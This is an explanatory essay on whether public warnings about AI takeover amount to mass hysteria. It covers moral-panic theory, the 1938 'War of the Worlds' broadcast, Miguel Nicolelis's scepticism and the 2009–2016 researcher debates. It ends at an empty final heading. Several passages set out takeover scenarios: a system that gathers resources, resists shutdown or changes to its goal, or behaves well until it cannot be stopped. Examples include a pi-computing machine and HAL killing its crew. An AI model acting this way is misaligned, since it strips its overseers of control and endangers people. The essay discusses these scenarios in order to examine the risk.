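# Do warnings about AI takeover cause mass hysteria? The debate over how to discuss speculative AI dangers

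## What the charge of mass hysteria claims, and how it could be tested

Since about 2013, some scientists, including the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, have complained that warnings of an AI takeover are alarmist. They say the people who issue these warnings claim more danger than the evidence supports, frighten the public and do harm. The harshest form of the complaint is that the warnings cause mass hysteria. Others answer that public worry about AI is reasonable, or that people have to be worried before they can see the danger at all.

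### The danger in dispute

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. People who take this possibility seriously class it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

The idea of an AI takeover is much older than today's AI companies. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably take control at some stage, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this could come about. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat every human at intellectual work could also design better machines, which could design better ones again. This might lead to a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Its makers would need to solve alignment, which means making the system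 pursue what they or its users intend, and nobody has yet shown how to do that for a system more capable than its makers. If they failed, the system would pursue some other goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and hard to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system would have reason to gather resources and keep people from switching it off. It might also behave well until nobody could stop it. Critics dispute different steps of this argument. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless engineers build one in. In 2023 some researchers dismissed the whole scenario as science fiction because they were confident that human-level AI was a long way off.

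### Four claims in one charge

Someone who accuses the warners of spreading hysteria is usually making several claims at once:

- The danger is unreal, or too distant to worry about now.
- The warnings have frightened the public.
- The fear does harm.
- The people who warn have other motives, such as money, attention or influence over regulation.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A hurricane forecast, for example, can be correct and still frighten people. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and much of the disagreement comes from people offering evidence for one claim as if it supported another.

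Opinion polls can help show whether the public is frightened, but not whether the danger is real, which depends on the technology and on how AI systems behave. Polls are also easy to misread, because most people will say they are worried about many things if a pollster names them. They can say this about an issue even when it has low salience, meaning that it ranks low among the things they care about.

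Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. They also worry about distress and about a cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to warnings after false alarms. The wording of a warning may affect how much distress it causes. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, and "efficacy" for the belief that a recommended action works and that one can carry it out. A fear appeal may affect frightened people differently if it gives them something useful to do.

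Motives are hard to prove, and proving them would show less than people tend to think. A chief executive who profits from describing a product as dangerously powerful may still be describing it correctly. Such a motive is a good reason to give less weight to the executive's word and more to evidence that can be checked independently.

### What "hysteria" and "panic" mean

Mass hysteria is an older medical name for mass psychogenic illness, in which symptoms that suggest a physical disease spread through a group but doctors find no physical cause. In a typical outbreak, according to *Characteristics of Adolescents Affected by Mass Psychogenic Illness Outbreaks in Schools*, one person develops headaches, dizziness, fits or fainting, and then others nearby do too. *Chronic mass psychogenic illness among women in Derashe Woreda* reports that about half of reported outbreaks occur in schools and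 29% in factories. *A case report of mass conversion disorder* describes a recent outbreak in rural Nepal, where 25 schoolgirls showed symptoms resembling spirit possession. All recovered within three months, after counselling and changes at the school.

Critics who speak of hysteria about AI mean it in the everyday sense of widespread, unreasoning fear, not physical symptoms such as fainting. We can test whether the fear is widespread by counting the people who have it. It is harder to tell whether the fear is unreasoning, because that depends on how dangerous AI is.

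"Panic" is similarly ambiguous. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) sorts the many uses of the word into two groups. The older meaning is extreme and groundless fear, and the other is flight in which people abandon even the strongest social norms, as when parents leave small children behind to save themselves. Fear need not lead to flight, and sociologists who looked for such flight rarely found it. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told a colleague that in nearly 700 field studies he could cite only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic.

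That colleague was the sociologist Lee Clarke, whose *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) reviews several disasters in which one would expect people to panic. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Guests in a room where about 1,200 had been sitting lined up calmly at the exits until smoke and flames came in. Some then screamed and pushed, but they did not fight each other to get out. Clarke thinks more would have lived if they had felt some urgency sooner. At the World Trade Center in 2001, almost everyone below the floors that the planes struck survived, in large part because the evacuation was orderly.

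Clarke concedes that no full survey of disasters exists, so the evidence that panic is rare comes from accumulated case studies rather than a measured rate. The cases also concern what people do in the minutes or days around a physical emergency, so they cannot show that years of warnings about a future technology leave nobody anxious. They do count against an assumption often behind complaints of hysteria, that ordinary people cannot cope with bad news. Officials have acted on that assumption before. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by Clarke's account, the utility's representatives withheld from the public and even government officials how serious things were, to limit panic. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, observe that people almost always attribute panic to the general public, although elites can fear panic, cause it and panic themselves.

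### Moral panic and the problem of proportion

Sociologists have a more exact term for a public overreaction, "moral panic", which Stanley Cohen introduced in a 1972 study of the British response to seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In a moral panic, as Cohen described it, a condition, person or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in stereotyped form, editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The trouble then fades or gets worse. The panic may survive only in folklore, or it may lead to new laws.

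Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into five criteria in 1994, which Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out with their original wording:

- Concern: worry about the behaviour of some group rises. Opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying are the usual measures.
- Hostility: people treat the group as an enemy of respectable society, a "folk devil" in Cohen's phrase.
- Consensus: society, or a good part of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault.
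- Disproportionality: concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify.
- Volatility: the episode erupts suddenly and subsides quickly.

Fear of an AI takeover fits this list awkwardly. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and in a takeover scenario the threat is a machine that nobody has built yet. AI companies could fill the role, but they are rich and well connected, whereas folk devils are usually marginal outsiders. Concern that rose steadily over a decade would also fail the volatility test.

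The most important criterion is disproportionality, since without it there is only concern, which may be sensible. Applying it requires an estimate of the harm. Goode's own example is the alarm over LSD in 1960s America, when the chair of a New Jersey state commission called the drug a greater threat than the Vietnam War. Claims about the drug's harm could be tested. The journal *Science* published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and later researchers refuted it. One could also compare LSD with alcohol, which did plenty of harm but caused far less outrage.

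There are no past AI takeovers to count, so whether public worry is excessive depends on how probable one thinks the danger is. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 80 million people, and a one-in-a-billion chance has the same expected toll as the certain death of eight. The same level of worry would be far too low in the first case and absurd in the second. Anyone who calls the worry a moral panic has therefore already assumed that the danger is small, and cannot use the label as evidence that it is.

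Some sociologists, such as Slačálek in *Morální panika a její kritici*, go further and argue that nobody can judge scientifically whether concern is proportionate to a threat. Goode replied to earlier critics that they contradicted themselves by claiming both that nobody can compare concern with threat and that the concern about LSD was a rational response to the threat. This objection is fair against anyone who makes both claims, but it does not help with a danger for which there are no cases to count. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks that the facts can often be known well enough, but grants that disputes become "somewhat intractable" when they are about the size of a potential threat. Garland also recalls that Philip Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the alarm about child pornography on the internet but concluded after looking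 into it that the problem was real and neglected.

Goode does offer clues that don't require an estimate of the total danger, such as false atrocity stories and rare bad outcomes presented as typical. These apply quite well to AI, because an invented anecdote about a machine is false whatever the probability of a takeover. Overheated language, another of the clues, is weaker evidence, because someone who correctly expected a catastrophe would also use strong words.

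Hindsight is a limited test of whether a fear was exaggerated. In *Moral Panics*, Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) mention the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the year 2000, as a case of great concern followed by minor and scattered trouble. But a quiet outcome alone does not show whether the threat was empty or people fixed it in time.

### The panic of 1938

The most famous case of mass hysteria in broadcasting shows why such cases should be reported with care. On the evening of 30 October 1938, the CBS radio network aired Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion. *The Fake News of Orson Welles* (Humanities, 2018) describes how Welles moved the story to New Jersey and told much of it through news bulletins that repeatedly interrupted dance music. The introduction made clear that this was a play, but latecomers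 missed it. The next day, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact." According to Snopes (2019), the paper reported that thousands had believed in the invasion and that the broadcast had caused traffic jams and interrupted religious services.

Two years later the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story academic backing in *The Invasion from Mars*, which estimated that about a million people had been frightened. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow disputed this estimate in Slate (2013). On the night of the broadcast, a ratings service, C. E. Hooper, had telephoned 5,000 households and asked what they were listening to. Only 2% named the Welles play or anything like it, and nobody mentioned a news broadcast. Cantril relied on a poll taken six weeks later, after newspapers had made the programme notorious, and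 that poll put the audience at more than twice any other known measure.

Cantril had a plausible defence: the later poll reached homes without telephones and small communities that the ratings services missed. Nobody knows how many listeners switched over from a rival station midway, either, so the size of the audience remains somewhat uncertain. The estimate has a worse fault, which no audience figure can repair. Cantril counted people who said they were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited" as if they had panicked, though a good radio thriller was supposed to excite people. Anyone reading a poll about AI could make the same mistake by treating "concerned" respondents as "hysterical".

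In *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, Pooley and Socolow (2013) found from archival records that the research team called its project the "Mass Hysteria Study", a name that assumed the conclusion from the start. Herta Herzog, a researcher on the project, interviewed frightened listeners at length. Her interviews could show how these people reasoned, including that some checked the story against other sources, but not how many people were frightened. The project's directors also badly needed publications because their main grant was coming up for renewal.

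There was little physical evidence of the panic. Cantril's researchers checked a rumour that a Newark hospital had treated several people for shock and found it was false. None of the six New York hospitals they asked had a record of a case brought in specifically because of the broadcast. Pooley and Socolow (2018) write in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* that, on a generous reading, fewer than 50 of about 130 million Americans were scared enough to flee outside. The historian A. Brad Schwartz, whose work they drew on, told Michigan Public (2015) that the hysteria "existed but it was smaller than people tend to think".

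Pooley and Socolow argue that the papers got it so wrong because radio had taken advertising from them during the Depression, and editors were glad of a chance to portray it as irresponsible. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Infamous “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast Was a Magnificent Fluke* offers a more innocent explanation, that anxious calls from some listeners convinced journalists the whole country was in uproar. Both may be right. The evidence against the panic doesn't depend on the editors' motives, because it comes from the telephone survey and the hospitals.

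Something similar happened decades later in Sweden, and this time researchers studied it systematically. A radio station broadcast a fictitious news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant, with radioactive clouds drifting over the south of the country. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic, and newspapers later wrote of people fleeing. Quarantelli recounts that a follow-up survey found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the programme at all, fewer than 1% had done anything in response, and nobody had fled.

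## Nicolelis's objection, 2013 to 2026

Miguel Nicolelis is a Brazilian physician and neuroscientist who spent much of his career at Duke University connecting brains to machines. He found ways to use electrical signals from a monkey's brain to move a cursor or a robot's legs. At the opening of the 2014 World Cup, a paraplegic man kicked a ball in an exoskeleton Nicolelis had developed. Since the 1990s he has also used artificial neural networks, simpler versions of those behind today's AI, to find patterns in brain activity, so he knows the methods he is criticising.

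Searches in English, Portuguese and Spanish found no statement by Nicolelis accusing anyone of causing mass hysteria about AI. Since 2013 he has said that no digital machine can have human intelligence, and more recently he has added that the companies promising such a machine are selling a mirage. He mostly argues about what machines can do and the motives of the people who build them, and says very little about whether the public is frightened.

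### From "hot air" to the "marketing of fear"

In 2013 Nicolelis rejected the idea of the singularity, a hypothetical moment when machines surpass human intelligence and keep improving faster than anyone can follow. He called it "a bunch of hot air", because "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it". He expected people to assimilate machines instead. Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013) also gives the opposite view, held by many scientists, that a computer could in theory equal the brain, given enough computing power and an understanding of how the brain works.

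Two years later he and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel made the case at length in *The Relativistic Brain*. Cicurel had once been on the other side, as a founder of Blue Brain, a project to build a synthetic brain by reverse engineering, according to a review of the book by Pacífico and Dantas (2023). The Nicolelis Lab presents the book as the manifesto of a movement to discredit "pseudo-scientific predictions" that machines will soon replace humans. Nicolelis defended the same thesis alone in *The human brain, the true creator of everything* (2018).

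The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo interviewed Nicolelis in July 2023, after ChatGPT came out. He called AI a marketing tool that gives employers power over workers. He also thought it was absurd for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to rate AI as ten times more intelligent than people because it is fast and speaks many languages. "The tortoise is extremely intelligent," he said. "It is slow." In *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis* (2023), the computer scientist Valdemar Setzer of the University of São Paulo reprinted the interview with a reply to every answer, agreeing with much of it and disputing some of the rest. By April 2025, according to Revista Fórum's *IA* (2025), Nicolelis held that AI is neither a panacea nor the end of times.

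He comes closest to a charge of alarmism in Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026), an interview from 17 August, where he accuses AI companies of the "marketing of fear". Terra explains this as a strategy that uses insecurity and urgency to get people to buy something. Nicolelis says the companies make no profit and so have to push up their valuations. They announce that they are creating "a true God", he says, which makes them look powerful, and people throw money into the pyramid.

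That could cover warnings of extinction, since a product that might end the world also sounds powerful. But he does not mention extinction in the interview, and the fear he describes looks more like an investor's or a manager's fear of falling behind. He also gives little evidence about motives. He says that the owners and chief scientists of these companies know they are not dealing with intelligence, but he names nobody who has admitted it. His remarks don't establish whether fear attracts investment, which is a separate question.

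In a talk in São Paulo on 1 September 2026, Nicolelis called AI "NiNa", from the Portuguese for "neither intelligent nor artificial". He said the brain is not a computer and "never was and never will be", according to Terra's *Nem inteligente, nem artificial* (2026).

### What a non-computable brain would require

Nicolelis's argument starts from evolution. "The brain is not a mechanism; it's an organism," he told Kathleen Miles of The WorldPost in 2015. Organisms result from a long series of accidents, and humans would not appear if evolution ran again. Nobody designed the brain, and Nicolelis thinks that people cannot reverse engineer something they have not built.

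This argument is hard to accept, because reverse engineering usually means working out how something works when you did not build it. The heart also evolved without a blueprint, and surgeons now implant pumps that do much of its work. Nicolelis's own experiments on monkeys suggest that a brain can be studied even though its evolutionary history can't be repeated.

He also argues from the brain's unpredictability, comparing it to the weather and the stock market. But an unpredictable system can still be computable. Meteorologists compute the weather every day, and their forecasts fail after a week or two because small measurement errors grow. That gives no reason to think the atmosphere does something no program could do. A program can simulate a realistic storm without predicting a particular real one, and a simulated brain could likewise behave like a person without predicting what any actual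 person will do. When Miles pointed out that people know how to build the internet even though they can't predict it, Nicolelis agreed that "you can create a Google" and insisted only that nobody could predict his searches, which building an intelligent machine doesn't require.

"Non-computable" has an exact meaning in mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following fixed rules. A function is computable if some machine of this kind gives the right output for every input. Turing showed that some functions are not computable. The best-known example is the halting problem: deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always decide this. One could then write a program D that takes the code of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when it runs on its own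 code. D then runs forever if P would stop, and stops if P would run forever. Run on its own code, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

Nicolelis is right that there are non-computable functions, and he makes a fair point about the Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following definite rules. People often stretch this into the claim that a Turing machine could simulate any physical process, which nobody has proved. But the lack of a proof isn't enough to support his objection, which depends on the brain having some process that no Turing machine could simulate and that matters for how people think.

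He and Cicurel do propose one. As Pacífico and Dantas summarise it, the brain is part digital and part analogue, and the analogue part consists of electromagnetic fields that Nicolelis and Cicurel consider non-computable. Danaylov (2015), in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, mentions that they call non-computable information "Gödelian" and offer 23 predictions through which experiments could refute the theory. They deserve credit for offering tests, but being analogue is not enough to make the fields non-computable, because engineers routinely calculate electromagnetic fields to whatever precision they need. A network could in theory outdo a Turing machine if its connection strengths were exact to infinitely many digits, but the noise in real neurons would swamp all but the first few.

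The word "Gödelian" refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who, Nicolelis told Miles, showed that mathematicians need intuition. Gödel proved something narrower in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and whose proofs a machine could check, there is a true statement about whole numbers that cannot be proved from those axioms. This doesn't show that humans can outdo machines, because a human has to know that the axioms are consistent to see that the statement is true, and for a complicated system people often don't know this. They can say only that if the axioms are consistent, the statement is true, and a machine can prove that as well.

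In the Folha interview, Nicolelis also claimed Turing's support. By his account, Turing knew that his machine would get stuck on some problems and would then have to consult an oracle, and "the oracle is a human being". Setzer, who had studied Turing's life, did not know the remark and wondered whether Turing had meant a formal device of logic. Turing did mean a formal device. In 1939 he introduced the oracle as an unspecified means of solving problems that no machine can solve, and added only that it could not be a machine. Nobody has shown that a human could solve such problems. A program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture about whole numbers stops only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who could always tell whether a program stops could settle every such conjecture.

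Nicolelis also lists creativity and the sense of beauty as non-computable. "What is the formula for beauty?" he asked Folha. Nobody has one, but neural networks learned to recognise faces from examples without anyone writing down a formula for that.

Setzer agrees that much of the mind is non-computable, but because he doesn't think the mind is purely physical. That would at least explain why a physical machine could not reproduce it. Nicolelis traces intelligence to organic matter, so he has to find his non-computable ingredient in physics, and so far he hasn't. He could still be right, but his argument doesn't justify saying "never" with such certainty.

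### Does a dangerous machine need a brain?

Even if no computer ever reproduces a brain, computers might still outdo people at most things, as they already do at chess, which is Nicolelis's own example. He told Folha that a program that beats the world champion is only more efficient, because chess has fixed rules, and that it could not survive match night at the stadium of the football club Palmeiras. Although the program, as Setzer observed, calculates where a grandmaster relies on intuition, it still wins. Nicolelis's stronger point is that such a program can't generalise. This was true of chess programs, but it is a poor description of current models, which write software, prove theorems and hold conversations.

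Part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means. Nicolelis defines it as a property that emerges when organisms interact with their environment and with each other, so he considers algorithms "not intelligent by definition". But how we define the word does not determine what an algorithm will be able to do. In a 2024 talk reported by Brasil de Fato, he said that no machine would ever have intelligence in this sense, then added, "At least the digital machines that we know."

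The "nor artificial" half of Nicolelis's slogan is weaker still. He argues that AI isn't artificial because humans make it, and Setzer replied that a tractor would then be natural too. Setzer also objected that nobody has shown that natural selection produced human intelligence. That objection is less convincing because it relies on Setzer's view that the brain does not produce thought, which few neuroscientists share.

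The argument that AI could take over depends only on machines being very good at pursuing the wrong goal. Such machines would not need minds like ours, a sense of beauty, or an understanding of why football fans fight.

Nicolelis has made part of this argument himself. In the Folha interview, the journalist Pedro Teixeira asked whether he agreed with the researchers and industry figures who saw risks to the human species. "The risks are tremendous," he answered. He said people must supervise these tools, because someone who gives an AI system a goal may not consider that the system could reach it by unwanted means. His example was HAL, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*. As he tells the story, HAL had to bring the crew to a certain place, and nobody thought to tell it not to kill them. The designers had overlooked the scenarios in which the mission succeeds but nobody survives.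 He added that when we delegate a mission, we cannot immediately supply all the restrictions that evolution has given us.

This is the alignment problem, and it rests on the same premise as his scepticism, that machines did not evolve as we did. In 2015 he took this to mean that they could never match us, and in 2023 that they might kill us while doing what we asked. The two claims are compatible, because a stupid machine in charge of something important can kill people, and he may have meant only that. His remedy, human supervision, should also work better on a stupid machine than on a clever one. But it is unfair to cite him as a scientist who thinks AI poses no danger to humanity. He has never explained how the non-computability of the brain would stop a capable machine with a badly specified goal.

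### His predictions and the record

Several of his claims were specific enough to check. In 2015 he told Miles that text composed by a computer would have "no subtleties, no metaphors, no second meanings and so no irony". In 2023 Setzer, who is not enthusiastic about AI, wrote that only people with a very good command of the language could match ChatGPT's prose, and that no computer scientist would have thought this possible in 2013. Current models produce metaphor and irony on request, though not always tastefully.

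In July 2023, Revista Fórum reported Nicolelis's prediction that ChatGPT would vanish as quickly as it had grown. More than a billion people now use AI.

In November 2025 he said that the AI bubble was "about to explode" and noted that the chip maker Nvidia was worth the equivalent of 16% of America's annual economic output (Santos 2025, *Nicolelis*). He may yet be right about a crash, but it would be weak evidence about what the technology can do, since the internet survived the dot-com crash of 2000.

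His claim that a computer "will never produce intuition" is harder to test, but he illustrated it with mathematics, where AI has since helped solve a famous problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). He describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). The proof is correct. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis",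 November 2026).

Nicolelis could reply that Alpöge supplied the intuition. This may be partly true of the early stages, but it fits badly with that account of the end. Or he could say that Claude managed without any intuition. In that case, the lack of intuition did not hold Claude back much and gives little reason for reassurance. The proof shows that a machine can do mathematics of this quality without being a copy of a brain, but not that brains are computable.

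In August 2026 Nicolelis claimed that ordinary people would notice no difference if AI disappeared. A billion people use AI, but that doesn't quite refute him, since people use plenty of things they could do without. A stronger objection is that he says in his own interview that human work in journalism, illustration and audiovisual production is disappearing, and that chronic use of AI damages creativity and attention. Those would be large differences to ordinary people. He may mean that AI gives them nothing they would miss, which is easier to defend. He also cites American research in which most companies that tried AI saw no financial gain.

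Nicolelis's skepticism about brain simulation has held up well. His main target in 2015 was the Human Brain Project, which had a billion euros from the European Union and aimed to model the brain in a supercomputer. Many neuroscientists shared his doubts, though Miles also mentions Winfried Denk of the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology, who thought a digital replica of a person's mind might be possible in about 40 years. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. The AI systems that exceeded Nicolelis's predictions came from training large networks on text and other data, which did not require copying a brain.

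### The harms he does fear

Nicolelis has his own warnings about digital technology. The lab's description of the 2015 book calls the belief that digital machines can emulate all human behaviour one of the greatest threats to our culture and freedom. He reasons that the brain adapts to whatever it does often. London taxi drivers, who memorise the city's streets, have a larger posterior hippocampus, a region important for memory, and he expects no such growth in drivers who follow GPS. In Deutsche Telekom's *Interview with Miguel Nicolelis*, he worries that brains overexposed to digital devices will come to imitate them and lose emotion and creativity. By August 2026 he was asking whether saving time is worth it if, six months later, your memory is withering and you can never again retain what you have just read.

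The prediction that people will permanently lose the ability to remember within six months is fairly clearly alarmist. The taxi drivers are decent evidence that skills depend on practice, but they are no evidence for this prediction.

Nicolelis's fear about work is better grounded. He imagines an employer telling a worker to accept a tenth of their current wage or lose the job to an AI application. If the worker believes the threat, it can succeed even if the application is bad at the job, so Nicolelis can think little of AI and still expect it to push wages down.

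Since 2025 Nicolelis has talked more and more about power. In Brasil 247's *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil* (2026), he accuses the big technology companies of trying to make AI an infrastructure that governments and individuals cannot do without, which would leave countries such as Brazil dependent on private platforms. He also criticises automated systems in courts and health care. He says that for the first time in history we have created something that can endanger our future by preventing us from knowing how to make that future ourselves. If that loss were permanent, it would come close to the definition of an existential risk, although it would be caused by dependence on companies and their products rather than by a machine seizing control. He told Terra that the companies call this future inevitable, but that "it is not true".

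## 2009 to 2016: researchers call the warnings premature, and others answer

Nicolelis holds that no digital machine will ever match a human mind, but most of the AI researchers who objected to talk of a takeover between 2009 and 2016 thought such machines might be possible. They thought it was premature to warn the public because the machines were so far off.

### The panel that wanted to reassure people

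In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading scientists to think about the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked them to address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxiety about it. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

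The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that I. J. Good had described, and about any large-scale loss of control. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, observed that radical predictions, even utopian ones, frighten people because they involve losing control of machines. One of the panel's three subgroups suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to turn attention to problems researchers could act on sooner.

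This advice to reassure the public was premature. Horvitz and Selman give no argument for the low likelihood, and they report that some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly, which would also help show how likely one was. The panel was more cautious about malicious software that could learn about its victims, and recommended research on it although the chairs knew of no such attacks.

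Researchers seem to have been calm mainly because of the state of the field. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. According to Selman's slides in *Intelligence Explosion*, the warnings in 2009 came from outside AI, and researchers felt they were too alarmist. Five years later a good fraction had changed their minds, mostly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Selman adds that nobody had predicted the success of neural networks, which many researchers had given up on.

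### The warnings of 2014

In the summer of 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that the danger of an AI takeover should be taken seriously. In the book's best-known image, quoted by BioEdge, he wrote that before an intelligence explosion "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". He added that we have little idea when the bomb will go off, and said explicitly that he was not claiming a breakthrough was close.

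Most people heard the warning from someone more famous. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked readers of *The Independent* to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that we would not tell the aliens to call when they got here, but that people were treating AI in more or less this way. In October Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

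Demons and bombs are both frightening images, but Musk's demon was also misleading because demons are malevolent. In Bostrom's argument, the machine harms people while pursuing some unrelated goal. Several critics then concentrated on refuting the idea of a malevolent machine.

### "The Myth of AI"

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had worked on face recognition, responded to Hawking and Musk that November on Edge, a website where scientists debate one another. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) called warnings of an existential threat a "silly way of expressing anxiety about where technology is going", though he said they might be useful as a call for more human control.

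Lanier's main argument is a thought experiment in which someone invents a cheap assassination drone that anyone can make on a 3-D printer. In one version teenagers or terrorists send out swarms of them, and in the other an AI does. The drones kill people either way, so Lanier concludes that the danger lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. In his view, society has to work out how to stop killer drones from spreading, and talking about the AI behind them avoids that difficult political question.

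This is sensible advice about drones, but the example works only because Lanier keeps the weapon the same and changes who controls it. A more capable controller could find other weapons, or get people to build them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that studied the dangers of advanced AI, replied that one might as well say humans rule the planet because of their actuators, such as their arms. Gorillas have stronger arms than humans, so physical strength doesn't explain why humans rule.

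Lanier also thought the mythology of AI did harm of its own. It led companies to promise too much, and the disappointment that followed dried up funding and ended careers. It also hid human work. Translation programs depended on examples from millions of human translators, who weren't paid for them because the service looked like the achievement of an independent machine. Lanier compared this to a religion whose priests get rich from offerings to the god. His argument is an early form of the distraction claim, and his point about translators was a good one. But it doesn't bear on whether a takeover could happen, since a company can underpay translators and also build something dangerous.

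Others joined the discussion on Edge. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the people who worried were merely extrapolating Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, saw no reason why an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, asked what an AI would gain by making itself impossible for outsiders to alter.

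MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) answers all three. MIRI did not assume exponential progress, and both it and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did. MIRI also did not expect a machine to lust for power. But a machine whose only goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would still do best by turning all available resources into computers and removing anyone who might interfere. The answer to Kelly follows from the same example. The machine would calculate fewer digits of pi if somebody changed its goal, so its present goal would give it reason to prevent the change.

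These replies are good, but they assume a machine that pursues one goal without limit. MIRI acknowledged that a machine might have a more modest goal, and referred readers to Bostrom's book for an answer. In 2014, nobody had built anything close to the pi machine, so it was fair to doubt that real systems would behave like it.

### Vacuum cleaners, Mars and the Luddite award

Rodney Brooks, who had spent decades building robots, wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that machines had become good at classifying things, but that a program that can pick out pictures of cats has no intentions and doesn't know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders.

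Brooks's best example was the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner that his former company made. It finds its way around a room, avoids stairs and circles a dirty patch until the patch is clean. Brooks thought it might have more volition than any other robot, yet it cannot distinguish a person in its way from any other obstacle.

Brooks thought a machine would have to understand the world, outwit people and either have dexterous hands or find other tools to out-manipulate us before it could be dangerous. He considered each of these much harder than getting an aircraft to land on a branch as a bird does, which engineers had managed only recently, after a century of flight. He thought that with spectacular luck we might have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, so he called worrying about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering".

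Brooks was right that the systems of 2014 had no intentions worth worrying about. But the Roomba is harmless because it is weak, and a powerful machine that didn't distinguish people from furniture would be fairly close to what Bostrom feared. Brooks's estimate of centuries is also hard to reconcile with his other evidence, an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI. They found that experts had predicted no differently from anyone else, and Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", which would make his own estimate a guess too.

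Tomaso Poggio, who studies vision and learning at MIT, gave a more careful reason for calm in his answer to Edge's annual question for 2015. He thought intelligence consists of solutions to many separate problems, so a superhuman machine was unlikely to appear suddenly, although it was better to err on the side of caution. If he was right, people would have time to notice each advance and adapt. The problems turned out to be less separate than they seemed then, since training one large network on text produced translation, programming and conversation together.

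In a well-known remark in March 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives on Mars yet, and if people ever do, overpopulation will develop slowly enough for them to notice. Ng needed to argue for the second point, because people would have much less warning if a machine improved itself quickly or hid its aims. Russell later replied that a better comparison would be moving the human race to Mars without working out what it would breathe there.

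In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, and singled out Musk and Hawking. Its president, Robert Atkinson, did not think either man was really a Luddite. He argued that their talk of doom would scare the public and policymakers and so reduce support for AI research, which would deprive everyone of the growth that AI could bring. His prediction failed, and investment in AI has grown enormously since. Musk himself had co-founded OpenAI a month before the award, and the company later released ChatGPT.

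### A letter worded to avoid alarm

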